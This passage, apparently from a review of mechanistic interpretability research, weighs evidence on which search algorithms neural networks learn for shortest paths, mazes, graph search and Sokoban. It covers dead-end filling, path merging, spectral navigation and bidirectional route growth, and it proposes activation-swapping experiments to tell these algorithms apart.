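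Whatever the scale, the circuit's answer must change at some point as the two weights rise. An unreachable node ends with the value 1,000, and a reachable node at distance 1,000 would have the same `h`, so the circuit would give both the same answer. An investigator could raise the weights gradually to find where the answer changes. The full network's answer may change at a different point, since it gets some nodes right that the circuit gets wrong.

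He and colleagues report no test on nodes that are reachable but far away, and their large test graphs were unlikely to contain any. Those graphs had either all possible edges or about half of them. A node in such a graph has many two-step routes from the source, and at least one of them usually has a small total length. Making the graphs larger therefore made this test less likely to reveal the shortcut.

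Another network in the same study shows that the name of a training task is weak evidence of which algorithm the network learned. It was trained on seven tasks, including one named after Dijkstra's algorithm and one named after Bellman-Ford. In both, the network receives a source node and edge weights and must output each node's predecessor on its shortest path from the source. The circuits for the two tasks overlapped considerably, and the network scored about 82% on each with larger graphs. It may well use one procedure for both, but nobody tested which one.

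### Filling in dead ends

The clearest result on mazes concerns dead-end filling, which works like this:

```
while some open cell, other than the start and the goal,
      has at most one open neighbour:
    turn that cell into wall
```

This solves every maze without loops, but in a maze with loops, some cells on the wrong route always keep two open neighbours, so the procedure never removes them. Here `S` is the start, `G` is the goal and `o` marks the cells in the answer:

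```
Maze             Dead-end filling    Shortest path
S  .  .  .  G    S  o  o  o  G       S  o  o  o  G
#  .  #  .  #    #  o  #  o  #       #  .  #  .  #
.  .  .  .  #    .  o  o  o  #       .  .  .  .  #
```

Dead-end filling removes only the cell in the bottom left corner and returns both ways around the loop. All four shortest-path algorithms return the top row.

Knutson and colleagues used this difference to test the two maze networks whose accuracy fell when the start cell had several neighbours. They added loops to loop-free mazes by opening each wall with a fixed probability. The accuracy of one network, DT-Net, fell quickly as they added loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. Its wrong answers still contained the loops. They then wrote a dead-end filling program and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops.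 The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

The shared mistakes are strong evidence because a wrong answer can mark any combination of cells, so two unrelated procedures would rarely make the same mistake. The average agreement alone would be weaker evidence, since every candidate gives the same answer on a maze without loops. But agreement was close to perfect across the whole range of loop counts, so easy mazes do not explain it. DT-Net was evidently not running any of the four shortest-path algorithms.

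Dead-end filling does not describe DT-Net completely either. The procedure never fills the start cell, so that cell's number of neighbours shouldn't matter. Yet DT-Net often failed when the start had more than one neighbour. Some of its answers were wrong by one or two pixels and others lacked large parts of the path, with no pattern that would suggest a modified rule. The description therefore holds only when the start is a dead end.

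The other network, PI-Net, rarely matched the program exactly. Its outputs mostly looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing. Exact matching counts one missing segment as a complete failure, so the score was low even though the outputs were fairly similar.

On mazes of 29 by 29 cells and larger, DT-Net's hidden state almost always ended up alternating between two patterns, while its answers stayed correct. Anyone swapping hidden states between two such runs would have to pause both after an even number of iterations or both after an odd number. Otherwise the swap would change the network's phase in this alternation as well as its information about the maze.

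Both networks were trained only on mazes without loops. The same comparison would be worth running on the cellular network of Etcheverry and colleagues, which was also trained only on mazes with a single solution.

### Covering more than one step per layer

A different kind of evidence is how far a network can search in a given number of layers. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way edges and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

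One proposal is that the networks merge paths. In this proposal, each node's activity stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and in each layer a node adds the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set. In a corridor with cells numbered from 0, each cell's set extends to the next cell after the first layer. In the second layer, cell 0 adds cell 1's set, so its own set extends to cell 2. Cell 2's set has grown in the same way and extends to cell 4, so cell 0 reaches cell 4 by adding it in the third layer. In the fourth layer, cell 0 adds cell 4's set and reaches cell 8.

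| Layers | One step per layer | One step per layer from both ends | Path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 32 |

A six-layer network was almost perfect at look-aheads of up to 20. Breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and value iteration cannot search that far in six layers if each layer performs one round, even when they start from both ends. This argument relies only on the network's answers and its number of layers. It supports any method that doubles its reach each round, not just path merging.

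Saparov and colleagues obtained more specific evidence by changing how strongly nodes read from one another and replacing node names in the input. These changes let them trace which information each important reading operation depended on. They searched 2,000 examples for an unbroken chain of merges leading to the answer, and found one in almost all examples for the trained networks, but not for an untrained network.

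A deeper network trained to advance one step per layer would have been a better comparison, because it could have shown whether the method mistakes breadth-first search for path merging. The analysis also discards operations that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes connected to the start or goal, so it could miss another procedure that the network uses as well.

Many of the networks' merges used smaller sets than were available. This may be why a network trained on look-aheads up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but no further. Full merging in six layers would have covered all look-aheads up to 20.

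Copying a node's state from one run to another could test path merging more directly. The test would use a node v far from the start, and a donor graph where v has the same outgoing edges but those edges eventually lead to the goal. The experimenter would pause both runs before a search from the start could reach v, then copy v's state from the donor run into the original run. A breadth-first search from the start would have stored nothing at v except perhaps its edges, which are the same in both graphs, so its answer should not change. Under path merging, v's set in the donor run may already contain the goal, so copying it could change the answer.

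Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that doubling of this kind is possible in principle. Their networks run depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can and backs up only when it finds no unvisited neighbour. This search finds a path, but not necessarily a shortest one. Two layers are enough if the network writes down each move. One part of the second layer gives every unvisited neighbour a high score, and another part gives the previous node a lower score, so the network backs up only when there are no unvisited neighbours.

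Such a network with k ≥ 3 layers can also check before each move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. For six layers this is 9 steps, fewer than the 20 that Saparov and colleagues' network handled. The two results are compatible because the formula describes one way of setting the weights, not an upper limit.

The results on learning are narrower. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training on suitable examples produces the two-layer version if the first layer is fixed in advance. For deeper networks, they proved only that the right weights exist. These results make path merging more plausible, but they don't imply that a network trained in the ordinary way will learn it.

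### Navigating by spectral coordinates

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths on unweighted graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The networks solved 99.4% of problems on new graphs. The researchers found no evidence that the networks used dynamic programming, and proposed a method they call Spectral Line Navigation.

The method first gives every edge coordinates, so that edges close together in the graph tend to have similar coordinates. It does this by building the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node and two nodes are neighbours if their edges share an endpoint. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the line graph's normalised Laplacian matrix that have the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. At each step, the method follows the edge at the current node whose coordinates are closest to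 those of any edge at the target.

In a corridor A–B–C–D–E, one eigenvector is enough. Up to a common factor, its coordinates are:

| Edge | AB | BC | CD | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

Suppose we are at C and want to go to E, whose only edge is DE. BC is 1.71 away from DE and CD is 0.29 away, so the method moves to D. It never computes a distance from an anchor or keeps a frontier.

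Three findings support this account. In a network with four attention heads (the parts of a layer that read from other positions), distances between edges in the first layer's activity correlated at 0.92 with distances in spectral coordinates. In the second layer, some heads read mainly from the edges at the current node and the edges at the target. A program that ran the method without a neural network was right on 99.3% of the test problems.

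Two problems weaken this evidence. Edges that are close in the spectral coordinates are usually also a few steps apart, so a network that stored ordinary step counts between edges could show a similar correlation. Cohen and colleagues also let the program use a different number of eigenvectors for different graphs. One was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the rest. A network would need some way to set that number before it had computed the answer.

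They did not report whether the network and the program fail on the same graphs. With about 500,000 test problems, each would have roughly 3,000 failures to compare. Matching failures made the case for dead-end filling convincing and could do the same here.

The number of layers is also weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses, even though some of the paths had nine steps. A shortest path of nine steps in a graph of ten nodes uses every node, and any additional edge would create a shortcut, so the graph must be a single corridor where the network only has to keep going. Small graphs have few places where the right choice depends on something far away, so two layers could find many of the paths without an unusual algorithm.

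Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction. A graph with ten nodes has up to 45 edges, so they expected a network to need more than 45 numbers per position to represent the line graph. A network with 64 learned the task and one with 32 did not, although the smaller one succeeded when they limited the graphs to 25 edges. Other methods that store something about every edge would need a similar number. Spectral navigation is a reasonable candidate, but step-by-step search remains possible until someone swaps the edge representations and checks which path the network takes.

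### Growing a route from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in planner. Its activity forms a grid that matches the board, and the network runs its three layers three times before every move.

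Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next leave it. The predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This suggests a search from both ends, because a search from the boxes alone would show no route near a target until it got there. However, the examples were selected, and the comparison with parallel bidirectional search is qualitative.

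The researchers also changed the plans. In 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, they wrote "never" into the squares of the short route and the first direction of the long route into the square where that route began. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar strength. The method worked less well for the boxes' routes, succeeding in 56% to 81% of cases.

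This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan, but it doesn't show how the network found it, because any planner that stores its route on the board would respond the same way. Telling search methods apart requires intervening while the route is still incomplete and predicting how the network will complete it.

An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), compared the network with A*, which works like Dijkstra's algorithm but adds to each label an estimate of the remaining distance. The network solves more puzzles when given extra computation before moving, but the puzzles that benefited were not the ones where A* expands the most nodes. This is weak evidence about how the network searches, because A* handles one arrangement of the whole board at a time, while the network updates all squares at once. The researchers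 also found no stored value for comparing complete plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's method from its weights. The network has separate channels for each direction. These channels are grids of activity that mark the squares where a box or the player will move that way. Small filters start routes at boxes and targets and extend them a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

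Interventions confirmed parts of this account. Clearing the stored activity of 59 route channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing the filters that let two directions suppress each other left both routes active. Strengthening the extension filters by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 puzzle.

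For telling the four shortest-path algorithms apart, the most useful finding is that a route's activity does not seem to depend on its length. Bellman-Ford and value iteration would need distance labels, and discounted value iteration would produce weaker values farther from the goal. The network tends to select short routes only because they usually connect first, which resembles a breadth-first search from both ends that records directions instead of distances.

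Unlike breadth-first search, which never withdraws a square it has visited, the Sokoban network removes routes that run into walls. Its filters for going straight are also stronger than those for turning, whereas breadth-first search extends equally readily in every direction. The network might therefore prefer a longer straight route to a shorter winding one, which breadth-first search would never do. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) used their understanding of the timing to make the network take the longer of two routes. A systematic comparison of straight and winding routes would show how closely the network resembles breadth-first search.

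### Bellman-Ford and value iteration

These studies give reason to doubt that a network's true algorithm will be one of the four on the list. DT-Net, Saparov and colleagues' transformers and the Sokoban network all did something else, as did He and colleagues' network when it judged reachability. Only the distance calculations in He and colleagues' smaller networks clearly belong to the family of Bellman-Ford and value iteration.

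None of the studies used interventions to distinguish between those two algorithms. The closest evidence comes from an analysis of the weights in He and colleagues' network without self-loops. It found the Bellman-Ford rule in the first layer but does not show that the second layer also uses it.

Copying activity from a donor run into a base run between the two layers could show whether the network runs Bellman-Ford or value iteration. If the edge from the source to u has weight 3 in the base and 1 in the donor, u will have those same values as its labels after the first layer. The donor's activity for u is then copied into the base, and the second layer runs with the base's edge weights. Bellman-Ford would keep the copied label of 1 because it is lower than the 3 computed from the base's edge, while value iteration would change it back to 3. The published circuit already shows where to look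 for the label.
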